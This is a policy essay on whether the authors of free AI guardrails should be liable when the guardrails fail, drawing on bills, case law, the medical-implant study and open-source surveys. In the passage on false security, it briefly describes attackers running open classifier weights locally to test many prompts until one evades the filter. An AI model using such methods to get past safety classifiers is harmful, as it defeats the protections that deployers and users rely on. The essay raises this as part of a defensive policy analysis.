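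Google and OpenAI both dispute that product law applies. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). According to *The Warning Label*, a newsletter by scenarica, no US appeals court has decided whether a generated answer is a product.

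### The guardrail as a component

If the retailer's chatbot is a product, the guardrail may be one of its components. *Garcia* sets out two ways in which a component's maker can be liable for an injury that the finished product causes:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

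The rule protects the maker of a sound component that somebody else uses badly. Without it, the maker would have to study every product that contained its part. Suppose the guardrail works as well as comparable tools, but the integrator sends it only the customer's question, not the chatbot's answer. The chatbot may then be defective, but the guardrail isn't, and its maintainer had no part in the integrator's choice.

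The maintainer would be at greater risk if it had helped the integrator. An engineer who spends a week adapting the guardrail for a shop that sells bleach, and recommends the threshold, may have participated substantially. Answering a question on a public forum almost certainly wouldn't be enough. Even joint design work isn't always enough. The court in *Garcia* cited a decision that a seat maker hadn't substantially participated merely by designing seats with the car's manufacturer.

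Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on an earlier language model. Conway held that Google wouldn't be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. The claim could continue because Garcia alleged more, including that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology and had supplied computing services the app couldn't have run without.

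The passage on public technology protects a researcher who publishes a method that a company later imitates. It helps the guardrail's maintainer less, because the integrator installed the maintainer's actual code. The maintainer's better argument is that strict liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products or components. The volunteer who wrote one check is not in that business. The small company that maintains the guardrail without payment probably isn't either, unless it uses the free tool to promote something it sells.

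If a court accepts that argument, the customer can still bring a product claim against the integrator for the whole chatbot. The EU's directive leads to a similar result, although an American court would reach it through case law that varies by state.

### From the 2023 cybersecurity strategy to current policy

The Biden administration proposed a similar division for insecure software in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It wanted Congress to make companies liable if they sold software without taking reasonable precautions to secure it. The legislation would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Open-source developers would not have been held responsible when a company built their components into a commercial product.

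The strategy also called for a safe harbour for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The standard for qualifying would have drawn on existing guidance, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. A company that followed the standard could have shown in advance that it had been careful, without waiting for a jury to decide what care required.

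Congress did not pass such a law, and federal policy has since moved away from the idea. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to require the government's software suppliers to submit machine-readable proof of their secure development practices, but he kept NIST's work on the guidance. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for suppliers to attest to those practices and let each federal agency decide what assurances to ask for. Agencies can still demand such assurances by contract, but those contracts give no rights to a private retailer's customers.

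The 2023 plan would have protected the volunteer and probably the small company, since neither sells the guardrail. The integrator would have been responsible for the security of the finished chatbot. But the plan was about insecure software, so it might not have covered a guardrail that was secure against attackers but missed a question about bleach.

### Who is a developer under the AI LEAD Act

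The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It defines an AI system as any software or tool that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by algorithmic methods. This definition almost certainly covers a guardrail, which decides whether to block a message. It probably also covers an evaluation tool that helps a company decide whether to launch a chatbot.

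A developer is any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for their own use or someone else's. The definition includes individuals and informal groups, and it has no exception for open-source software or for people who earn nothing. The small company that maintains the guardrail is therefore a developer. The volunteer probably is too, because the check for household advice is software that makes a decision.

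A deployer uses or operates an AI system. The retailer is the chatbot's deployer, and the integrator is both the chatbot's developer and a deployer of the guardrail inside it. A deployer is treated as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm.

The bill's definition of a substantial modification creates a problem for open-source authors. It covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, but an open-source licence authorises everyone to change the software. Under a literal reading, an integrator could rewrite the guardrail for a new purpose without making a substantial modification, and the original author could remain liable for the result. A court could avoid this by distinguishing general permission to change the code from approval of a particular change, but the bill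 doesn't draw that distinction.

### The claims and the ban on waivers

The bill gives injured people four claims against a developer:

- **Careless design.** The claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- **Inadequate instructions or warnings.** The developer must have known of the risk or had reason to foresee it.
- **Breach of an express warranty.** This includes any material statement of fact, promise or description about the system.
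- **A defective and unreasonably dangerous system.** The developer is strictly liable for the harm the defect causes.

The bill's warranty claim would matter a great deal to open-source projects because its definition of an express warranty, unlike existing warranty law, doesn't mention a sale. If a free guardrail's project page says it "blocks prompt-injection attacks", that statement could be enough to support a claim when the guardrail fails to block one and someone is harmed. The strict liability claim doesn't require a sale either, since it applies to a system's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and uploading a free package is a form of distribution.

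The bill also covers more types of harm than ordinary product law does, including financial and reputational injury. An individual whose data an attacker stole through a free tool might therefore not have to overcome the economic loss rule. Section 301 lets only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers sue, even though the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". A retailer that lost sales to a tool's false alarms apparently couldn't bring its own claim.

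Section 201 forbids developers to include contract language or terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for these harms. Such language would be unenforceable, and including it would be grounds for a lawsuit. The "as is" clause in nearly every open-source licence is an obvious target, though an author could use the word "unreasonably" to argue that excluding liability for something given away is reasonable. Apache 2.0 is in a better position than the MIT licence because it excludes liability except where the law requires otherwise.

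### When the developer can't pay

Under section 302, a deployer can be held liable in a developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October that one developer, Character Technologies, was bankrupt after several lawsuits and revenue problems. But the rule would have helped few of its users, because the company ran its own app and there was usually no separate deployer to sue.

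The retailer's customer would benefit more. If a court found the guardrail defective and awarded the customer $60,000 that the volunteer couldn't pay, the customer might recover it from the retailer. The volunteer might still be liable, because the retailer could then demand that money and its legal costs from him.

The bill would require the court to dismiss the deployer from the federal claim if the developer is in the case and able to pay, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. The bill refers to "the developer" as though there were only one, but this chatbot has at least four: the language model's company, the integrator, the guardrail's maintainer and the volunteer. It isn't clear which of them would have to be in the case for the court to dismiss the retailer. The customer could probably still sue the retailer under state law for its own careless advice, since the bill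 replaces state law only where the two conflict.

Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would also have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers, and identify that agent to the Attorney General. A student in Norway who uploaded a guardrail to PyPI without doing so could face a court order to stop making it available to Americans.

### The case for the bill and its prospects

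The sponsors argue mainly from incentives, writing in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that AI companies often put getting to market quickly ahead of safety. A federal law would also give victims in every state the same basic claims and spare them the dispute over whether software is a product. Both arguments are strong for a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people. The first hardly applies to a volunteer who wrote a free safety tool, because they have no commercial reason to rush and can't recover the cost of insurance by charging users.

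The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* objects that the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The firm thinks this could be unfair and raise constitutional problems. An author who published a guardrail as free software in 2024, relying on the licence's disclaimer, could face a claim under rules that didn't exist then, and couldn't recall the copies already distributed.

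Congress could fix much of this with one amendment limiting "developer" to people who supply AI systems in the course of business. Injured people would lose little, because they could still sue the integrator.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. Unless it becomes law first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so Hawley or someone else would have to reintroduce it. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a discussion draft of a much larger AI law with nearly the same four claims against developers. Senators from both parties have also pushed for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable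 For Rogue Hacks*).

### Safe harbours, certificates and open-source shields

Other proposals specify what developers must do to be protected from liability. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, but it stalled in committee. The bill would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI models and applications. An early version gave developers of certified systems a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has instead proposed liability shields for open-source AI that vary with the level of risk.

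| Design | Who is covered | What protects them | Who pays for an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour in the 2023 strategy | Companies that sell software | Following a recognised standard for secure development | A seller that didn't follow it |
| AI LEAD Act | Anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and some deployers | Reasonable care against some claims, but not against strict liability | The developer, or the deployer in its place |
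| Certification under SB 813 | Developers who seek a certificate | A certificate from an approved body | An uncertified developer, or the injured person if the defence succeeds |
| Risk-tiered shield | Developers of open-source AI | Publishing openly, within the limits for the level of risk | Whoever used the tool, if they were at fault |

A safe harbour gives companies a clear standard to meet before anything goes wrong, which also makes the risk easier to insure. Its drawback, as with the Cyber Resilience Act, is that secure development doesn't show how well a guardrail recognises dangerous answers. The volunteer wouldn't need the safe harbour if the law covered only commercial sellers. If it also covered him, he would have to document his work as a company does to get the same protection.

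SB 813's approach is attractive for a technology that changes every few months, because certifiers can test the product itself and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But developers would choose and probably pay their certifier, so a lenient one might attract the most business. If a bad certificate defeated a customer's claim, the customer could be left trying to sue the certifier. The free guardrail's author would probably never apply for certification, because the tests cost money and a new release might need new ones. An expensive competitor could then have a defence that the free tool lacked, even if the free tool caught more attacks.

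A shield for open-source developers avoids that problem, because a volunteer gets protection without buying anything. It also reflects how little control authors have over what others do with their code. But it is hard to decide how to measure risk, because the same guardrail might filter jokes in a game and medical questions in a hospital, and its author may not know about either. If the risk tier depended on the use, the author couldn't tell in advance whether the shield applied. A tier based on what the author published would be more predictable, and a small model that only labels messages as safe or unsafe should be in a low tier. Even then, the shield should not cover someone who knowingly leaves a stolen publishing key active.

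Developers could instead earn protection through disclosure. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from many claims if they published a model card and certain design information, and if a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the AI in their work. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. This division is sensible when somebody trained reads the output before acting on it. The Act wouldn't protect whoever wrote the retailer's guardrail, because the chatbot answered the customer directly, without a professional involved.

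### Bills that would override state law

All the claims the customer can bring today come from state law, so a federal law that overrode it could change the author's position more than any of these proposals. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal a state's law by itself. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and stop states from penalising AI developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

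Blackburn's draft combines the two approaches by overriding some state AI laws while creating new federal claims. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, would set uniform national duties for developers. It would leave the states their general law, including judge-made common law such as negligence and much of product liability. Ball argues in the draft that a patchwork of state rules is especially hard on start-ups and open-source communities. That is a fair point, since a volunteer can't follow fifty sets of testing and reporting rules.

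Whether the customer's claim survived such a law would depend on the law's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations didn't stop a widower from suing an engine maker under common law. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices blocked common-law claims over a device that federal regulators had approved. If Congress banned state "requirements" for AI without saying more, the guardrail's maintainer could argue that a negligence judgment was one of them.

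The main objection to a broad override is that it could remove a remedy without replacing it. An override could also limit the states' own enforcement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI in a single day in October 2026. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act lets states give people stronger protection than the federal minimum.

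Under a law like Ball's, the free guardrail's author would escape most state rules written specifically for AI developers, but the customer could still sue for negligence. The White House's rule on unlawful use might help the author if a criminal got past the guardrail to plan an attack. It wouldn't help in the retailer's case, because the customer did nothing unlawful when he asked how to clear a drain.

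## Whether liability would make free safety tools better or scarcer

Supporters of laws like the AI LEAD Act expect liability to make developers more careful. It could also make developers of free tools stop publishing them. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for guardrails, and the closest evidence comes from medical implants.

### The case for making authors liable

The economic case for liability has three premises:

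1. Authors can prevent failures for less than the failures would cost.
2. Authors will prevent them if they have to pay for the harm.
3. The tool's price spreads any remaining cost among the people who benefit from it.

Strict liability can give a company that sells a guardrail a reason to test it. Suppose a defect has a 1% chance each year of causing a $600,000 injury, which makes the expected loss $6,000 a year. Tests costing $2,000 a year would halve that chance, so the total expected cost would fall to $5,000. A strictly liable company will run the tests because it keeps the $1,000 saving, and with 10,000 customers it can recover the other $5,000 by charging each of them 50 cents more a year. Without liability, it might skip the tests, because the injured person usually isn't its customer.

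Suppose a volunteer gives the same guardrail away and owns $50,000. He can't pay more than he owns, so spending $2,000 on the tests would reduce his own expected loss only from $500 to $250 a year. Economists call people "judgment-proof" when they can't pay the full damages a court orders. He also has no customers to charge. His cheapest option is to stop releasing new versions, though he could still face claims over the copies people already have.

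Maintainers can prevent some failures more easily than others. A maintainer can replace a stolen publishing key in minutes and warn users about a reported bug almost as quickly. It is much harder for a maintainer to find out in advance that a guardrail will miss a question about bleach in one particular shop. The integrator knows what the shop sells and could find the problem with a few dozen test questions.

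Users also control the settings. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the model's conclusions. OpenAI didn't intend the model to be used as a chatbot, but tested it as one because it couldn't stop people from trying. A large company has the resources to check a few likely misuses like this, but a volunteer usually doesn't. If a tool's author had to pay even when an integrator had chosen a careless threshold, integrators would have less reason to choose a good one.

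The case for liability is therefore strongest when a funded company fails to protect its publishing system or ignores a known flaw, and weakest when a volunteer's guardrail fails to catch one harmful message in a product the volunteer did not know existed.

### The case that liability drives authors away

The opposing argument is that liability would make free tools scarcer, because unpaid authors gain little by publishing. Even a small legal risk can outweigh that gain, and an author who wins a lawsuit may still have to pay a lawyer. An author deciding whether to quit also has no reason to count the loss to the tool's users.

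This argument depends on authors knowing about the risk and giving it more weight than their reasons for publishing. Many write a tool because they need it themselves or want a reputation in the field. They already publish even though negligence law applies to them in principle.

It also assumes that losing the tools would be bad. If an author withdraws a guardrail that misses most harmful messages and its users switch to a better one, people are safer. But fear of lawsuits doesn't remove the worst tools first, because careful authors are more likely than careless ones to hear about a new law and withdraw their tools.

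### Medical implants after 1990

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied the effects of lawsuits against companies that supplied cheap materials to makers of medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials.

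Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had long told implant makers that its materials weren't made for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. That warning, which resembled an "as is" clause, didn't prevent the lawsuits.

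Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that kept supplying them demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new inventions by counting US patents. Their data covered 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, divided into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They classed a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in implant patents after 1990 with the change in other medical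 device patents.

On average, an implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than if it had followed the trend in other devices, a drop of about 36% from the expected 1.54. Patenting in implants and other devices had moved together before 1990, and the gap then widened as more suppliers left.

Several checks support the explanation that lost supplies caused much of the fall:

- Implant patents by US companies fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States.
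- The number of implant operations showed no significant fall compared with other procedures, so weaker demand probably wasn't the main cause.
- Companies that moved their research from implants to other devices could explain at most 17% of the effect.
- Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate.

The suppliers' patents on the affected plastics did not decline significantly, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for those plastics. The decline was among implant makers, including small companies and those with the most valuable patents.

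In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials and parts from liability if they don't help design, test or produce the implant and what they supply isn't itself dangerous or defective. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss them from a lawsuit early. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the law in five cases and won all five.

Implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices four or five years after the law passed. The evidence that the law caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the earlier fall. The difference between the periods before and after the law was significant only at the 10% level, and implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities.

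Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefit from missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That figure doesn't fully subtract the injuries those devices might have caused, so it isn't the net cost of liability. The version published in an economics journal (Galasso and Luo 2022) has the same main conclusions.

Other research suggests that liability doesn't always discourage invention. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore in which large US companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research. Their own earlier work found that medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over a type of device reduced launches of new devices of that type but didn't slow the companies' patenting, and appeared to lead them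 to develop safer devices. The implant case shows the effect liability can have on a supplier that earns almost nothing from the risky use.

### How far the comparison holds for free guardrails

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. They expect trouble where large companies supply many markets, their small customers may go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to divide liability for it by contract. Guardrails meet these conditions fairly well. A start-up that sells a chatbot may be unable to pay for a serious injury, as Vitek was, and the victim would then look for a richer defendant.

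That defendant is unlikely to be a volunteer. DuPont's closest counterpart is a company such as NVIDIA or OpenAI, which gives away a guardrail as a minor part of a large business. It could lose a lot of money in court, earns little or nothing directly from the free tool, and could withdraw the tool with little effect on its main business. But a free guardrail can help it sell chips or models, so it might accept more risk than DuPont did.

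If a supplier withdrew a guardrail, integrators could still launch chatbots without it, whereas an implant maker can't make implants without materials. There might then be as many chatbots as before, with less protection and so more injuries. On the other hand, a company that withdraws an open-source guardrail can't take back the existing copies, and somebody else can maintain them, while DuPont's customers had to look for another factory.

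The 1998 law would also be hard to copy. DuPont supplied a general-purpose plastic that others turned into a medical device, whereas a guardrail's author designs the safety function that a victim complains about. If the shield excluded defective components, the author would have to argue in every case about whether the guardrail was defective, and early dismissal would be much less likely.

### Making the businesses that profit pay

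The middle position, which EU law broadly follows, makes businesses liable but not volunteers. An integrator usually meets all three conditions in the case for liability, since it can test the finished chatbot, often has insurance or at least some assets, and charges a price. Liability also makes a good free guardrail more useful to the integrator, because it doesn't have to pay for injuries the guardrail prevents. Making the guardrail's author liable, however, gives the author a reason to withdraw it.

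One weakness of this position is that the injured person may have nobody left to sue if the integrator goes bankrupt. Legislators could address this by requiring integrators to carry insurance, but insurers are currently excluding AI risks from many policies.

The second weakness concerns companies that give tools away to promote a business. They profit from the tool, so they should be liable, but they are also the most likely to behave as DuPont did. One compromise would limit such a company's liability for its free edition to what it controls, namely its publishing system, its response to reported flaws and the truth of its claims. It would remain fully liable for editions it sells. Injured people would lose some claims, but they could still sue the business that offered them the chatbot.

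### Surveys and forecasts from open source

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) shows how open-source developers react to new legal duties, although it isn't a liability law. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a survey that the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) ran in January 2026. Its 843 respondents were recruited through the Linux Foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media, so they weren't a random sample of the industry.

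Two-thirds of respondents (66%) knew little or nothing about the act, up from 62% a year earlier. The rise could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Of the 404 respondents who had at least heard of the act, 41% said their organisation hadn't yet determined whether it applied to them. People can't respond to a legal incentive they don't know about, which weakens the arguments that liability will improve tools or drive authors out.

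Lawson also surveyed 109 non-commercial developers, whom the act doesn't cover. Of these, 13% believed it applied to their contributions and 61% were unsure. While 58% said they would carry on contributing as usual, the other 42% included people who hadn't decided. Clear information would reassure 59% of them, they said, and the European Commission published its guidance on open source only after the survey. Unclear law can therefore discourage people even when it imposes no duties on them.

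Of 194 manufacturers, 40% expected to raise prices because of the act. Those that had settled on a figure expected an average rise of about 4%. Among the 54 small and medium-sized manufacturers, 47% expected to raise prices. These are forecasts, but they support the premise that businesses can pass on legal costs, which volunteers can't do.

Lawson's estimate of the cost of private forks gives a rough idea of what companies would pay if maintainers left. A private fork is a company's own copy of an open-source project, which it changes and maintains itself. The average organisation had 86 of them and spent 60 hours on each for every release. At $50 an hour, that comes to $258,000 per release cycle, or $3,000 per fork. Small organisations spent $7,350 in total, and those with more than 5,000 employees spent $557,600.

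These cost figures come from a separate 2025 survey of 236 organisations. The organisations already had the forks for other reasons, so the act didn't cause the costs. A guardrail model might also cost more to maintain than an ordinary library, because somebody has to collect new attacks and retrain it.

### What has changed in practice

There is little evidence so far that the act has improved security. In Lawson's survey, 32% of manufacturers said they listed the software components of all their products, 34% said they regularly assessed the security of the open-source parts they used, and 51% said they waited for the original project to fix security flaws. None of these figures had changed significantly since the year before. They are early figures, because the survey took place eight months before the act's first reporting duties began.

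Lawson also examined automated security scores for 12,863 open-source projects. The average score was 79% for fixing known vulnerabilities but only 1% for signing releases, which helps users check that a release really comes from the maintainer. The scores date from 2024 and 2025, too early to show most of the act's effects. Projects with contributors from more organisations tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.57. More contributors may improve security, or organisations may prefer projects that are already secure.

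Newly published vulnerabilities in a similar set of projects rose 394% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Lawson attributes much of this to AI tools that find more flaws, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse or that the law had an effect.

Organisations have started to spend money and time on compliance. Kamdem announced a 2026 project to prepare the FreeBSD Foundation, which supports a free operating system, for the act. The Eclipse Foundation released free tools that help small companies list their software components and write the required documents (Loungou, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit*, 2026). Both efforts are responses to the law, but neither yet shows that users are safer.

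Most of the people expected to do the extra work are unpaid. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. According to Tidelift's *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source*, 81% of maintainers who earned most or all of their income from their projects spent more than 20 hours a week on them in 2023, compared with 27% of those who earned some income from maintenance. Pay probably lets maintainers spend more time on their projects, but projects that need more work may also attract more pay. Tidelift has an interest in the question, since its business is paying maintainers on behalf of companies.

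### How liability could change a guardrail

A liable author has reason to make a guardrail too strict. When a guardrail misses a dangerous answer, somebody may be injured and sue the author. When it blocks a harmless customer, the shop usually loses only money, which it generally can't recover from the author. In the earlier example of a million messages, the stricter setting produced 1,332 extra false alarms for each extra catch, and an author worried about lawsuits might choose it anyway. Doctors face a similar incentive to order unnecessary tests, a practice known as defensive medicine. Shops would eventually loosen the threshold or switch the guardrail off, which could leave their customers less protected than they would be with a moderate default.

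Authors may also describe their tools less precisely, since precise claims are the easiest to sue over, and this makes it harder for users to choose between guardrails. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its model. That statement helps companies choose a guardrail and also protects OpenAI, so fear of liability doesn't always make documentation worse. The law could encourage such statements by protecting authors who publish accurate test results along with the limits of their tests.

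Liability could make maintainers more or less open about failure reports. A public report that a guardrail misses questions about cleaning products is proof that the maintainer knew, so a nervous maintainer might move such reports to a private list. But a maintainer who knows about a flaw and warns nobody is in a worse position if a court later orders them to hand over their records. Volunteers are more likely to think of the risk of public reports than the risk of keeping them private, because they seldom have a lawyer to explain disclosure.

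Companies might also replace free downloads with paid online services. A service has a price, keeps logs and lets the company fix a flaw for everyone at once, so it suits a liability system much better than a download does. But researchers couldn't inspect the model, and customers would have to send their messages to another company. Small businesses would lose the most. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan (2025) that OpenAI's free classifiers could help small enterprises that couldn't train their own.

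### The dispute over false security

Some experts think a free guardrail can make its users less safe. David Krueger, a professor at the Canadian AI institute Mila, argued to Nolan that publishing OpenAI's classifiers helps attackers as well as defenders. Someone who has the weights can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts on their own computer until one gets through. Attacks found this way sometimes also work on closed models, so the release could weaken systems whose owners never installed the classifier. A company that believed it was protected might not notice such an attack.

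Mavroudis accepts that publication may cause some "short-term pain", but he expects defences to become stronger once many researchers can study them. Robert Trager, whose group found a way past the major developers' safeguards, thinks that determined attackers will succeed with or without the weights, and that a free classifier is therefore useful for stopping less determined people.

Trager and Krueger are partly talking about different users. The retailer's customer wasn't attacking anything, so publishing the guardrail's weights didn't increase his risk, and Trager's argument fits his case well. Krueger's concern matters much more to a company whose AI assistant can read confidential files. That company shouldn't depend on a classifier that attackers can practise on, unless it has other safeguards behind it.

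A free classifier leaves a company worse off mainly if the company installs it and then drops a better safeguard, such as staff review. Neither side gave Nolan data on how often that happens, so the claim that free tools create a false sense of security is plausible but untested.

Making authors liable for everything their tools miss wouldn't fix false confidence and could increase it, because a company that expected OpenAI to pay for its losses would have less reason to keep other safeguards. Liability for exaggerated claims would address the problem more directly.

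John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worries that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, everyone will end up with one company's view of safety. Liability could make that more likely. If courts treat the best-known guardrail as evidence of reasonable care, companies will choose it for legal protection even when a lesser-known one suits their customers better.

### Paying for better tools

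A public fund can pay for improvements without threatening the author with liability. In the earlier example, giving the volunteer $2,000 for tests would prevent $3,000 of expected harm a year, and it wouldn't matter that he owned only $50,000.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the best-studied public programme. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compared projects supported by the agency's main fund with a statistical estimate of how they would have developed without the money. The funding increased code changes, proposed changes and newly opened issues, but had no significant effect on the number of releases, contributors or closed issues. Existing developers apparently did more work, but the study didn't measure whether the software became more secure. Domenech Burin works for the agency, though she reported the disappointing results too.

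Earlier research found that donations don't consistently lead to more development work, according to *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026). Donors usually don't tie the money to a particular task.

GitHub pays maintainers who take part in a three-week security programme with training and expert help. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the company had paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, or $10,000 each. The projects found and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and published 191 new vulnerabilities. The first 71 projects also fixed over 1,100 flaws that an automated scanner detected, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*.

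These results are more concrete than a count of code changes. Attackers also used leaked credentials to reach the users of guardrails-ai and LiteLLM, so $10,000 looks like a modest price for finding such leaks. But GitHub gives no figures for similar projects that received no money, and some maintainers might have fixed the problems anyway. The programme also doesn't test how many dangerous answers a guardrail misses.

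AI companies already pay for some of this work voluntarily. Anthropic, AWS, Google, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to OpenSSF's *Tech leaders invest $12.5M in open source security*. ROOST, the non-profit that worked on gpt-oss-safeguard, has $27 million for free safety tools, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models*. This funding puts part of the cost on businesses that profit from AI, as the middle position on liability would. But the companies can stop paying at any time, and they may prefer to fund tools that they themselves use. In September 2026, Fermigier still listed who pays maintainers as an unresolved question.

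Shared testing would help most with missed answers. Shops that sell household chemicals could each contribute 20 questions to a common test set and publish the results for every popular guardrail. They would have to keep some questions secret, or developers could train their guardrails to pass the test without improving them much otherwise. Retailers could then use relevant evidence to choose a guardrail, and volunteer developers would learn what to fix without paying for the tests. The EU's planned security attestations could spread the cost of security checks in a similar way.

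None of this money would go to a customer whose lungs are already damaged. A no-fault fund could compensate him without a lawsuit against the author. Congress set one up for vaccines in 1986, when it limited the manufacturers' liability, and a tax on each dose pays for it. A free guardrail has no price to tax, so the money would have to come from the companies that sell or run chatbots. A flat levy would charge careful companies as much as careless ones, so each company's levy would need to rise with the number of injuries its chatbots had caused.
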